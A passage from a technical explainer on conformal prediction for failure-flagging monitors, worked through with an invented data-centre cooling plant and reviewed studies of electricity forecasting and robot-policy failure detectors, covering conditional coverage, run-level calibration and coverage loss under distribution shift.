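A larger calibration set doesn't help if the misses are concentrated in one kind of weather. Suppose one in 20 of the invented plant's overheating days falls in a heat wave. A flag that misses every failure in a heat wave and catches all the others has a miss rate of exactly 5%, so it meets the marginal bound and would also meet a calibration-conditional bound.

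The plant's own score, the forecast error, could plausibly cause this. A sticking valve makes the temperature depart from the forecast, which raises the score. But in a heat wave the hall may warm slowly and predictably past 25°C, and the score stays low because the forecast is still accurate.

False alarms can cluster in the same way. If 5% of ordinary days fall in heat waves, a flag that goes up on all of those days and no others has a false alarm rate of 5%. The learned controller would then never run during heat waves, when savings on cooling might be worth the most.

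Vovk and, separately, the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that no procedure can give a useful guarantee of 95% coverage in every situation without assumptions about the distribution. The version in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook concerns situations described by continuous quantities, where an exact situation has zero probability of recurring. Any procedure that guarantees coverage of 1 − α in every such situation, for every distribution, must include each conceivable outcome in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α.

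For a flag calibrated on failures, the prediction set is the set of scores that raise it. By the theorem, the flag must therefore go up with probability at least 95% in every situation and at every score, including the lowest scores on ordinary days, so its false alarm rate would be at least 95%. A flag that ignored the sensors and went up at random on 95% of days would meet the same guarantee with no more false alarms.

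The proof is short.

1. Pick any exact situation x, say 31.37°C outdoors with the servers at 62.4% load, and any score s, however harmless it looks.
2. Alter the distribution of failures very slightly, so that with a tiny probability η (eta) a failure occurs at exactly x with score s. Under the altered distribution, every failure at x has score s.
3. The guarantee covers every distribution, including this one. So the flag must go up at x and s with probability at least 1 − α.
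4. Among n recorded failures, the chance that even one comes from the alteration is at most nη. The procedure can't distinguish the two distributions from the data except with that probability, so under the original distribution the flag must go up at x and s with probability at least 1 − α − nη.
5. Since η can be as small as we like, the bound is 1 − α.

This argument holds however smooth and well behaved the original distribution is, so a procedure that is valid for every distribution is uninformative for all of them.

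The theorem doesn't rule out guarantees that rest on assumptions. Lei and Wasserman also showed that, under suitable conditions, conditional coverage is achievable as the amount of data grows without limit. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that approximates both conditional guarantees if the scores follow a mixture distribution. A flag may also work well in every situation at a particular plant, but its operators would need evidence about the plant to know that, because the conformal theorem doesn't guarantee it.

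### Guarantees for named groups

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, looked for a useful compromise between guarantees for the average and the individual case. One candidate is to require coverage within every set of situations that contains at least a share δ of cases. For failures, the operator can achieve this simply by lowering the overall target miss rate from α to αδ. Even if every miss then falls within one such set, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α.

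Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate in every set that contains a tenth of failures requires an overall target of 0.5%, which takes at least 199 recorded failures. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better than lowering the overall target in this way. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes this kind of guarantee as a trivial consequence of ordinary conformal prediction.

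Guarantees become more practical when the operator defines the groups in advance. The plant could sort its failures into "heat wave" and "other weather" and calculate a separate threshold for each. If all the failures are exchangeable, those within a group are exchangeable too, so the ranking argument applies within each group. This is Mondrian conformal prediction again, which Luo and colleagues used with "unsafe" as the group. The operator must define the groups without looking at the calibration data, and must know which group today belongs to before deciding whether to raise the flag.

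The minimum of 1/α − 1 cases now applies to each group, so guaranteeing a 5% miss rate in heat waves requires 19 heat-wave failures. If one failure in 20 happens in a heat wave, the plant must record about 380 failures to get 19 of these. At one failure every 200 days, that takes about 208 years. Until then, the flag must stay up throughout every heat wave, and the PID controllers must run the hall. That might be sensible anyway, because nobody has enough evidence about how the flag performs in that weather.

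Finer groups require more failures. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as hot weather, high load, weekend and recent maintenance, make 16 groups, which need at least 304 failures in total, and more if the failures don't divide evenly. Each group's true miss rate also depends on which failures happened to be used to calibrate it. With 19 independent failures in each group, there is about a 90% chance that at least one group has a true miss rate above 10%.

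Separate thresholds also can't fix a score that doesn't distinguish failures from ordinary days. If heat-wave failures produce forecast errors of only 0.3°C, the threshold for heat waves must drop to about that level, which will flag nearly every hot day. The miss rate will stay within its bound, but only because the learned controller hardly runs.

Luo and colleagues leave guarantees of this kind to future work. They suggest that a driver warning with a 95% guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining would be very useful, but add that it would have to work with little data. That seems hard to achieve for rare failures.

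### Good averages in electricity forecasting

Electricity forecasters use conformal prediction to put intervals around future demand or prices, and they have enough data to check how the error rate varies around its average. An error here is an outcome outside the interval. This is comparable to an error by the flag, although the forecasting studies do not monitor controllers.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, forecast hourly day-ahead power prices in Great Britain for 2025. A neural network's 90% intervals contained the price in 89.5% of the 8,759 hours, but in only 12% of the 52 hours when the price rose above £200 per megawatt-hour. Conformal recalibration, updated daily from the previous 60 days of errors, raised coverage to 90.0% overall but to only 19% in those 52 hours.

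This happens because the recalibration pools the errors from all hours, then moves every interval's lower bound by one amount and every upper bound by another, so it can't widen the intervals only when a price spike is likely. The 52 hours are also only 0.6% of the year, so a forecaster could miss all of them and lose just 0.6 points of overall coverage. A standard benchmark model in the same study had 89.3% coverage overall but 6% in those hours.

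| Forecast | Coverage in all hours | Coverage above £200 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 12% |
| Neural network, recalibrated daily | 90.0% | 19% |
| Standard benchmark | 89.3% | 6% |
| Quantile regression forest | 91.7% | 71% |
| Combination of all three models | 90.0% | 65% |

These figures group hours by the price that occurred, not by what forecasters knew beforehand, so even an ideal forecaster would look worse on the hours with extreme prices. Suppose prices equal a predictable value plus random noise, and the forecaster knows the distribution of both. The forecaster's 90% interval covers 90% of outcomes in every situation, and it misses those where the noise is large. Selecting extreme prices partly selects for those misses.

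The quantile regression forest's results suggest that selection isn't the main explanation. This model builds its forecasts from past prices in similar conditions, so it retains earlier spikes that the neural network smooths away. It covered 71% of the expensive hours, so many of them were recognisable in advance. Combining the models raised coverage in those hours to 65%, with an average interval only £0.30 wider than the neural network's original. Better information about when spikes occur therefore helped far more than recalibration. The evidence still comes from one market, one year and 52 hours, and Agrawal and O'Sullivan give no confidence intervals for these coverage figures.

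Demand forecasts can have the same weakness. In *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, Wang and Hyndman (2026) predicted daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, one to seven days ahead. Demand there rises in cold and hot weather, as people heat or cool buildings. Their method, which adjusts its thresholds as errors come in, kept coverage close to the 90% target at most horizons, overall and in rolling 100-day windows.

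Wang and Hyndman nevertheless warn that this does not imply good coverage in extreme temperatures or at high demand. They recommend checking how often, and by how much, demand exceeds the upper bound in high-demand periods before using the intervals to set reserves of generating capacity. They did not report such a check themselves, so their warning does not rest on a measured failure. But a rolling average could hide the problem. If the intervals missed all seven days of a heat wave and covered the other 93 days in the window, coverage would be 93%, which is above the target.

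### Misses in the same storm

Even a guarantee for each situation would not determine how many flags fail together. Suppose a company runs 100 halls like the invented one, each with a flag that misses 1% of failures. If each hall has one failure, the expected number of misses is one.

If the misses are independent, there is a 37% chance of no misses and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of more than five. But if all the flags rely on the same weather feed, and the failures happen during a storm that might cut it off, there could be a 99% chance of no misses and a 1% chance that all 100 halls overheat without a flag. Every flag has a 1% miss rate in both cases, and the conformal bound permits either.

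The difference appears in the variance. For N halls with miss rate m and correlation ρ (rho) between the misses of any two halls,

variance of the number of misses = N m(1 − m)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 100 halls and a 1% miss rate, this is about 1 if the misses are independent and 99 if they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 11.

Whether this matters depends on who relies on the flag. Luo and colleagues compare an individual driver with a company that runs a large fleet. Most drivers will never be in more than one collision, so it makes little difference to them whether a missed warning coincides with someone else's. The company, however, could face many missed warnings at once. Luo and colleagues think this is unavoidable when the data are allowed to be dependent, and suggest that insurance could reduce the risk. An insurer covering several such fleets might well have the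 same concern.

They also argue from their driving data that users need not worry much about correlated misses unless the test cases are highly correlated. Across 100 random splits of the Lyft data, the variance of the miss rate stayed below 0.003 at every target. But they pooled and shuffled the scenes before each split, which spreads cases that share a storm or a faulty sensor across both halves of the data. These splits therefore can't show whether misses would cluster on the road. At a 6% target with 50 calibration failures, the Beta formula predicts a variance of about 0.0011 from the random choice of calibration data alone, not far below the 0.0014 they measured.

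A fleet solves the shortage of failures. One hundred halls that each overheat once in 200 days produce a failure every two days on average, so the company could collect the 99 failures needed for a 1% target in under seven months instead of 54 years. Pooling failures this way requires the halls to be similar enough for their failures to be exchangeable. The halls would also share one threshold, so an unlucky set of calibration failures would affect all of them. With 99 independent failures, the chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 2% is 0.98^99, or 13.5%.

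The corrected threshold from the Beta calculation can limit this shared luck, but it controls only the long-run miss rate, so a storm could still cause 100 misses in one night even if that rate is 1%. To limit the risk from storms directly, the company could treat each storm as a single case and score it by the lowest score among the halls that overheated. Calibrating on past storms would then limit the chance that a new one causes any unflagged failure. For a 5% limit, the company needs records of at least 19 storms that caused overheating, which would take almost ten years to collect at two a year.

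## Flagging a whole run instead of a single moment

The five-minute readings from one day should be grouped together, as should the halls that overheat in one storm. In the invented cooling plant, each calibration case is one day's largest forecast error, so the 5% bound covers the whole day. Calibrating on individual readings would provide many more cases, 57,312 from 199 days, but the bound would then apply to a single check, and the flag can go up at any of 288 checks a day.

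### From 1% per check to 94% per day

Suppose a threshold has a false alarm rate of 1% per check. If the checks are independent, an ordinary day gets through all 288 without a flag with probability 0.99^288, or 5.5%. About 94% of ordinary days therefore contain a false alarm, and the learned controller hardly ever runs until midnight. For T independent checks with false alarm rate α,

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − α)^T.

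Dependence between the checks usually lowers this figure. An ordinary day has 2.9 readings above the threshold on average, but they tend to come in bursts. If every burst lasts an hour (12 readings) and bursts start at random, about 21% of days contain one. If all the checks in a day always gave the same result, only 1% of days would contain a false alarm. With a rate of 1% per check, the daily rate can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, so operators can't work it out without looking at whole days.

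A much stricter threshold would work however the checks depend on one another. The chance of at least one false alarm never exceeds the sum of the chances at the individual checks, so a 0.017% chance at each of the day's 288 checks keeps the daily rate at or below 5%. But a conformal threshold that strict needs at least 5,759 calibration cases. If the operators compare the reading at 14:05 only with past readings at 14:05, they get one case a day and need almost 16 years of ordinary days.

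Pooling readings from all times of day would supply 5,759 cases in 20 days, but it breaks exchangeability. As an extreme example, suppose the score changes only at midnight. Ten days then supply 2,880 readings but only ten different values. At an error level of 1%, the formula puts the threshold at the 2,853rd smallest reading, which comes from the day with the highest score. A new day exceeds that score with probability 1/11, so the false alarm rate per check is 9.1% instead of 1%. Each pooled reading has 287 identical copies in the pool and the new reading has none, so the new one is easy to identify. Real readings are less alike, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

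*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) monitors a small robot policy and switches to a larger one when a risk score crosses a threshold. Chen calibrated the threshold on individual steps from the early part of runs without failure, to target a false alarm rate of 10% per step. Because steps within a run are correlated and the threshold varies over the run, Chen claims no guarantee for whole runs, treats the 10% as a nominal target, and reports how often AEGIS actually switched. AEGIS also blocks switches during the first fifth of a run and caps their number, which should limit false alarms but provides no formal guarantee.

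### One score for each run

The simplest remedy is the one that the invented plant already uses, which is to calibrate on the highest score of each run. A flag that compares every reading with one fixed threshold goes up at some point in the run exactly when the run's highest score exceeds that threshold. So if the operators apply split conformal prediction to the highest scores of past ordinary runs, they get

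P(the flag goes up at any time in an ordinary run) ≤ α.

The ranking argument requires only that the runs be exchangeable, so readings within a run can depend on one another in any way. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* reduces each robot run to a single number for this reason. It also warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changing surroundings can make later runs differ from earlier ones.

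Some monitors combine two scores. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) prove in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that the bound still holds if the monitor raises a flag only when both scores are above their thresholds, because the combined flag can't be raised more often than either flag alone. If one score is enough to raise the flag, the false alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two individual rates. In the invented plant, a forecast-error flag and a fan-vibration flag, each calibrated at 5%, could together interrupt up to 10% of ordinary days.

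The noisiest part of the run determines a single threshold, which can then be too high for quieter parts. Suppose the invented plant's forecasts are usually off by 0.2°C at night but by more than 1°C in the early afternoon, when server load changes quickly. The threshold of 1.8°C then mostly reflects the afternoon errors. If a valve sticks at 03:00 and causes an error of 1.2°C, six times the usual error at that hour, the threshold is too high to flag it.

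### Thresholds that change during the run

A threshold can instead vary over the run, following the score's normal course. The usual method is functional conformal prediction, which treats a run's whole curve of scores as a single data point. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in full for robots in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, using only successful runs.

1. Give all calibration runs the same length by repeating the last score of any run that finished early.
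2. Divide the runs into two groups. Park and colleagues put 30% in group A and 70% in group B.
3. From group A, compute the mean score μ(t) at each time t and a width σ(t), which is the largest distance from the mean at that time once the most unusual runs have been left out.
4. For each run in group B, compute D, the largest value of (score − μ(t))/σ(t) over the run.
5. Let h be the conformal quantile of the D values. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + hσ(t).

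As with the highest score, the guarantee is that at most a share α of ordinary runs are ever flagged. The first group fixes the shape of the threshold, so D is another score with one value per run, and the ranking argument applies to it. A badly shaped threshold makes the flag less useful but doesn't invalidate the bound. Repeating the last score also preserves the bound, because the same rule applies to every run. The invented plant doesn't need that step, since every day has 288 readings.

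The method needs separate data for shaping the threshold and for calibrating it. Of the plant's 199 ordinary days, 60 would go to shaping and 139 to calibration, which is plenty for a 5% false alarm limit. With ten robot runs, three would go to shaping and seven to calibration, and seven runs can't support a limit below 12.5%.

A changing threshold is more complex than a constant one, and how much it helps depends on the policy. Park and colleagues compared the two methods on two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left unflagged. A monitor that never flags a run scores 50%. For OpenVLA, both methods scored about 85% on tasks that the monitor had seen in training. For π0, the changing threshold scored 89% and the constant one 73%.

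Engineers sometimes use a third kind of threshold, which resembles a functional band but lacks its guarantee. They set a separate threshold for each moment, based on the scores of all successful runs at that moment. These thresholds also follow the normal course of the score, but each one limits false alarms only at its own moment, so false alarms can accumulate over a run with many moments, as they do over the plant's 288 checks.

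### Warnings with a required lead time

Calibrating a threshold on successful runs does not limit missed failures or late flags. Most evaluations count a flag raised five minutes before the hall passes 25°C as correct, even if the PID controllers need half an hour to cool the air.

In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) add a warning system to an already trained policy. The user chooses how long before a failure the warning must come, whereas the flight-test monitor of Feldman and colleagues had a fixed lead time of a quarter of a second. Katz, Braimah and colleagues prove that the rate of failures without a warning that early stays below any limit the user sets. The proof holds for any policy, provided that the calibration episodes and the new ones are exchangeable.

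The ranking argument gives a simple bound of this kind. Suppose the operators of the invented plant want 30 minutes' notice. For each recorded failure, they take the highest score between midnight and half an hour before the hall overheated, and ignore everything later. With 19 failures and a 5% limit, the flag goes up whenever a reading reaches the lowest of these 19 scores. If the next failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones,

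P(flag at least 30 minutes before overheating | failure) ≥ 95%.

A longer lead time usually means more false alarms. Faults show up more faintly early on, so the threshold has to be lower, and each ordinary day has 288 chances to reach it. Some failures may give no early sign. If a power supply burns out and the hall overheats ten minutes later, the highest score up to half an hour before the overheating is an ordinary day's score. One such case among the 19 can lower the threshold so much that most days are flagged.

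Katz and colleagues address this problem by training the warning system to raise few false alarms. In systems with a small number of states, where they could calculate the lowest possible false alarm rate, the trained warning system came close to it. They also tested it on a simulated walking humanoid and a simulated quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose relatively gradually. This is encouraging, but it was observed in those simulations and is not guaranteed by the theorem.

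### What monitors for robot policies have achieved

Engineers have tested run-level flags mostly on robot arms, where a run is one attempt at a task. Römer and colleagues compared several monitors on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. They calibrated each monitor on 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 for each of the two real tasks.

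- FAIL-Detect (2025) learns what a policy's camera observations look like in successful runs and scores how unlikely the current one is.
- STAC compares the plans that a policy makes at two consecutive steps, over the period that both plans cover. Large disagreements suggest erratic behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* combines it with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress.
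- FIPER, Römer and colleagues' own monitor, requires two signs at once: unfamiliar observations, and a policy that is unsure what to do next. To measure the second, it samples many possible actions and computes how widely they scatter.

The tasks were familiar, but in most test runs the engineers changed something, such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. The table shows averages over the five tasks and false alarm limits from 1 to 10%. The last column gives the average time of the first flag for the failures each monitor caught, as a share of the longest allowed run.

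| Monitor and threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs left unflagged | Time of first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's score, constant threshold | 55% | 84% | 35% |
| STAC, constant threshold | 52% | 83% | 42% |
| FIPER, constant threshold | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| FIPER, functional band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| FIPER, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 65% | 30% |

The false alarm bound doesn't cover FIPER's headline result, shown in the last row. FIPER flagged 35% of successful runs there, although the limits averaged 5.5%. With a functional band, which has a guarantee, it caught 72% of failures. That is still clearly better than the 55% for FAIL-Detect's score at the same false alarm rate, though the flags came later. Römer and colleagues reimplemented FAIL-Detect's score, and its original developers might have got better results with it.

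Even the guaranteed thresholds produced false alarms in 13 to 17% of successful runs, probably mainly because conditions had changed and the bound applies only to runs like those used for calibration. Two other departures from the theorem may have contributed. FIPER learned what is familiar from the same runs it used for calibration, whereas the proof requires separate data. The real tasks also had ten calibration runs each, which can't support a false alarm limit below 1/11, or 9.1%, so the standard formula would have given an infinite threshold at nine of the ten limits.

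The comparison also shows that results depend heavily on how a monitor combines scores over time. STAC originally added up its disagreements from the start of the run. Römer and colleagues found that this can improve accuracy but delays the flag considerably, and that it works best where failed runs last much longer than successful ones. The sum is then large mainly because the run is long. Run length would not help in the invented plant, where every day has the same length. FAIL-Detect originally used only the current moment's score. With a separate threshold for each moment, this flagged most successful runs, as we would expect from repeated checking. Adding up scores over a short sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed the flag only slightly.

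#### Tasks the monitor has not seen

FAIL-Detect, STAC and FIPER learn only from successful runs, while SAFE (2025) also learns from failed ones. It monitors vision-language-action policies by training a small network on their internal activations to predict whether the run will fail. For training, SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the moments before anything went wrong.

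Park and colleagues consider that wasteful, because much of a failed run is normal. Their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, is also trained only on labels of whether each run failed. Training pushes the highest score of each failed run above the highest score of each successful one, and then favors low scores before the sharpest rise and high scores after it. This suits run-level calibration well, because a constant threshold flags a run when the run's highest score exceeds it.

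They trained the monitors on 210 simulated or 72 real runs. For tasks seen in training, they calibrated a functional band on the successful runs from a further 35 simulated or 12 real ones. For new tasks, they had to calibrate on successful runs of the tasks seen in training. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over false alarm limits of 15, 20 and 25%. Of the two versions of SAFE, it includes the one that was more accurate in most of the tests.

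| Policy and tasks | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Hide-and-Seek, seen tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 82% | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 87% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| π0.5, a second simulated benchmark | 79% | 64% | 86% | 71% |
| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 99% | 80% | 97% | 91% |
| π0.5, real robot with kitchen items | 78% | 88% | 97% | 97% |

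Hide-and-Seek did better than SAFE on new tasks in all five settings, but its accuracy on the second benchmark still fell by 14 percentage points. Exchangeability may not hold when the robot calibrates on stacking cubes and then has to place one in a container. Park and colleagues say it holds approximately and note that the scores of successful runs looked similar on old and new tasks. Balanced accuracy can't confirm that the false alarm limit held, because it combines false alarms with missed failures. The limits are also high. At 20%, the invented plant would have about 73 needless handovers a year.

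To measure how early the flags came, Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to mark the start of each failure on video. Four researchers checked a sample and agreed with 91% of its marks. On the simulated household tasks, Hide-and-Seek flagged failures before the marked start, by an average of 2 to 8% of the run's length. The version of SAFE in the table flagged them late on average in three of four settings, by 27% of the run's length in one. These averages include only the failures each monitor caught.

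#### Calibrating on deliberately disturbed runs

A robot's surroundings can change even when its task doesn't. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepared SAFE for this by adding disturbed runs to its training and calibration data. They put distracting objects in the scene, reworded the instructions, and let the policy try again. For OpenVLA in simulation, this added 23 successful runs to the 42 from undisturbed conditions. For π0 on a real arm, it added 9 successful runs to the original 14.

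The evaluation used F1, which combines the share of flags that mark real failures with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over false alarm limits from 10 to 90%. The test runs also contained disturbances, and those on the real robot added new objects and tasks.

| Setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Flag every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
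| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE's F1 score everywhere, but for π0 on the real robot, flagging every run would have scored higher than either, because about 58% of those runs failed. In the invented plant, where one day in 200 fails, flagging every day would score only 0.01, so its operators can learn very little from these F1 values. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't report how early the flags came. They also say that adding disturbed runs doesn't restore exchangeability, and that the monitor may still do badly on kinds of disturbance they didn't include.

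#### Seven calibration runs in a data centre

The two-armed robot in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* plugged in cables at a real data centre. A technician more than 7,000 miles away steered it, so the monitor evaluated a person's actions rather than a learned policy's. Attempts lasted between 18 seconds and 3 minutes, and the usual failure was a dropped cable.

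The score came from a model that predicts what the gripper cameras will show next and how uncertain the prediction is. The engineers smoothed this uncertainty, took the highest value of each run, and calibrated on seven successful runs with a false alarm limit of 15%. On tasks that were not new, the flag caught 95% of nine failures and raised no alarm on 88% of successful runs, averaged over 32 random splits of the data. The engineers give no warning times, but in one example the score rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable.

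The 88% has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the splits. The engineers suspect that some splits were unrepresentative. Chance alone would produce about this much variation. If the threshold is the highest of seven calibration scores and the test set contains seven more successes, ranking them at random gives a standard deviation of about 16 points. So the result is consistent with the guarantee, but seven runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate an operator should expect.

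### What counts as a run when the plant never stops

A robot's attempt at a task ends when it finishes or runs out of time, but a cooling plant runs continuously. Römer and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with walking robots that must hold a certain speed. They address it by setting a maximum length and a clear objective for that period, such as staying within a tolerance. "Stay below 25°C from midnight to midnight" meets both conditions, but so would the same limit over a week or a whole season.

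For the invented plant, the choice looks like this:

| Length of a run | Runs in 199 days | Shortest record for a 5% limit | Flagged ordinary runs per year at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 199 | 19 days | 18 |
| Week | 28 | 19 weeks | 2.6 |
| Quarter | 2 | nearly 5 years | 0.2 |

Longer runs seem to need far more data because 5% of weeks is a much stricter limit than 5% of days. It allows only 2.6 flagged weeks a year. To have only 2.6 flagged days a year, the operators would need a daily limit of 0.7%, which takes at least 139 ordinary days, about the same as the 133 days in nineteen weeks. In general, the shortest usable record is about as long as the average interval the operators want between false alarms, whatever length of run they choose.

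The time lost to false alarms also stays about the same. If flags go up at random times and the PID controllers then stay in charge until the run ends, a 5% limit means losing about nine days of operation a year, either as 18 half-days with day-long runs or as 2.6 half-weeks with week-long runs. The operators are therefore choosing how many interruptions they get and how long each one lasts.

The stronger reason to prefer one run length over another is that runs of some lengths resemble each other more. Days differ in a regular pattern, since server load may be lower at weekends, but every week contains the same seven days. A seven-day heat wave produces seven unusual days in a row but only one or two unusual weeks. Weeks are therefore likely to be closer to exchangeable than days are. Quarters are worse than either, because a summer quarter doesn't resemble a winter one. Comparing summers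 only with other summers would take 19 years, and by then the operators would have replaced the servers and the learned controller.

Long runs also make flagging look more effective than it is. Park and colleagues count a failure as caught if the flag goes up at any point in the run, which is reasonable for an attempt that lasts a minute. In a week-long run, a chance flag on Monday would count as catching an unrelated valve fault on Saturday, even if the operators had returned control to the learned controller on Tuesday and the flag gave no protection. The operators could avoid this by setting the earliest and latest times at which a warning counts as useful.

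Overlapping runs would repeat the problem of pooled readings on a larger scale. Starting a new 24-hour window every five minutes would turn 199 days into about 57,000 runs, but neighbouring runs would share all but one or two of their readings. Runs that don't overlap have a smaller problem at their edges. If a slow fault begins at 23:00, the largest error resets at midnight while the fault is still developing, and a failure at 00:10 comes too early in the run for 30 minutes' notice. Starting runs at an hour when faults are less likely to be developing would help a little.

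For the invented plant, treating each day as a run and setting separate thresholds for warm and cool seasons is probably a sensible compromise. Each season needs only 19 ordinary days for a 5% limit, and the operators get feedback every midnight. They still need data from both seasons. A record of 199 days that begins on 1 October ends in the middle of April, so it contains no summer days, however the operators divide it into runs.

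## How much coverage is lost when conditions change

If the hypothetical cooling plant has records only from October to April, its threshold is calibrated only for those months. In July the false alarm rate might stay near 5% or climb to 50%, depending on how much the scores change in hot weather. Without some information about the size of that change, we can't use the calibration data to predict how well the flag will perform in summer.

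### What changes in a working plant

In *RareCP*, Heurich, Granz and Landgraf (2026) distinguish gradual drift in forecasting models' errors from switches between distinct, recurring regimes. Infrastructure shows both patterns, along with changes that have no precedent in its records.

| Change | Example at the invented plant | Can past data represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | Hot afternoons in July | Yes, once the record includes a summer |
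| Slow wear | Filters clog and fan bearings loosen | Roughly, if the data are recent |
| Abrupt regime change | A tenant starts running heavy computations at night | Only if the hall has run that way before |
| New equipment or layout | Two more cooling units, or a different arrangement of racks | No, until new data accumulate |
| Changed operator behaviour | Technicians start adjusting valves by hand | Only data from after the change |

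The controller's own actions can also change the data. Several of these changes can happen at once, for instance when operators install new cooling units just before the first hot week of the year.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is a common measure of how much two distributions differ. It is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event:

d_TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

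The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same values. If 5% of winter days and 20% of summer days have a score above 1.8°C, the winter and summer distributions are at least 0.15 apart. They may be further apart, because the two percentages might differ more for another set of scores.

Abrupt changes can produce large total variation distances. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after a shift. In the tasks where coverage collapsed, this gap was between 0.68 and 0.96, and the total variation distance is at least as large. With a gap of 0.68, 10% of scores could exceed a threshold before the shift and 78% after it.

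### The bound on lost coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound on lost coverage that holds for any data, exchangeable or not. The operator gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, with higher weights for cases that seem more relevant to today. The new case always has weight 1. Each case's share of the total is

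sᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases at or below it hold a share of at least 1 − α. The new case's share doesn't count towards this total, because the procedure treats its unknown score as infinite. With equal weights of 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ sᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ),

where the sum runs over the n calibration cases.

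- Z is the whole sequence of calibration cases followed by the new one, in the order they occurred.
- Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped.
- d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) measures how much this swap changes the distribution of the sequence. If the data are exchangeable, it is zero for every i and the usual guarantee returns, whatever the weights.

If the cases are independent, d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. The factor is two because the swap puts each of these two cases in the other's position.

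The proof extends the ranking argument. Suppose someone picks one of the n + 1 cases at random, with probabilities equal to the shares. By the definition of a quantile, its score is at or below the weighted quantile of all n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α. However, the flag applies to the new case rather than a randomly picked one. Swapping the new case with case i changes the probability of any event by at most d_TV(Z, Zⁱ), and averaging these limits, weighted by the shares, gives the sum in the bound.

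The same bound holds if we measure the distances between sequences of scores instead of sequences of full sensor data, and the distances between scores are usually smaller. Suppose the invented hall gains forty servers, which warm the air and change the sensor readings a lot. If the model forecasts the warmer air as accurately as before, the forecast errors don't change, so the flag loses no coverage.

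The bound limits how much coverage can be lost but doesn't predict whether coverage will fall or rise. If forecast errors grow in summer, more ordinary days exceed the winter threshold and false alarms increase. If the errors shrink, the false alarm rate falls below 5%, and the threshold is probably too high to catch some faults. For a flag calibrated on failures, lost coverage means more missed failures.

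### A worked example

Suppose the plant's 199 ordinary days are independent. The newest 99 have the same distribution as today, but the oldest 100 are at a distance of 0.15 from it, perhaps because technicians replaced several fans in between. With equal weights, each case has a share of 1/200, so

loss ≤ 100 × (1/200) × 2 × 0.15 = 0.15.

The bound therefore allows a false alarm rate of up to 20% instead of 5%.

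Now suppose the operators discount each day by a factor of 0.97. Yesterday has a weight of 0.97, the day before has 0.97², and so on. All the weights, including the new case's, add up to about 33.3. The oldest 100 days together contribute only 1.5 of this, or 4.5%, so

loss ≤ 0.045 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.014.

The false alarm rate is now at most 6.4%. But the new case's share of the weight has risen from 0.5% to 3%, leaving 97% for the calibration days. An error level of 1% requires a threshold with 99% of the weight at or below it. No finite threshold has that much, so the flag would never go up. The same is true of any error level below 3%.

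Even at 5%, the threshold depends heavily on recent days. Calibration days with scores above the threshold can have at most 2% of the total weight, and each of the last 13 days has more than 2% on its own. So if one of those days has the highest score on record, that score becomes the threshold.

| Weights | Bound on lost coverage | Lowest usable error level |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, all 199 days | 0.15 | 0.5% |
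| Discount of 0.97 per day | 0.014 | 3% |
| Equal, newest 99 days only | 0 | 1% |

The method in the last row does better than discounting in both columns, but it requires knowing when the change happened. Discounting is for operators who don't know that, and it takes time to help. Ten days after a change of this size, the discounted bound would still allow a coverage loss of 0.21.

The bound can be far from the actual loss. In this example, the newest 99 days and the new day are exchangeable. With equal weights, the new day is flagged if its score is among the ten highest of all 200. Even if all ten of those scores always came from these 100 days, the new day would have only a 10% chance of having one of them. So the false alarm rate can't exceed 10%, half of what the general bound allows. This argument works because we know which days are exchangeable, whereas the general bound has to hold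 for every pattern of change.

### Recent data and rare events

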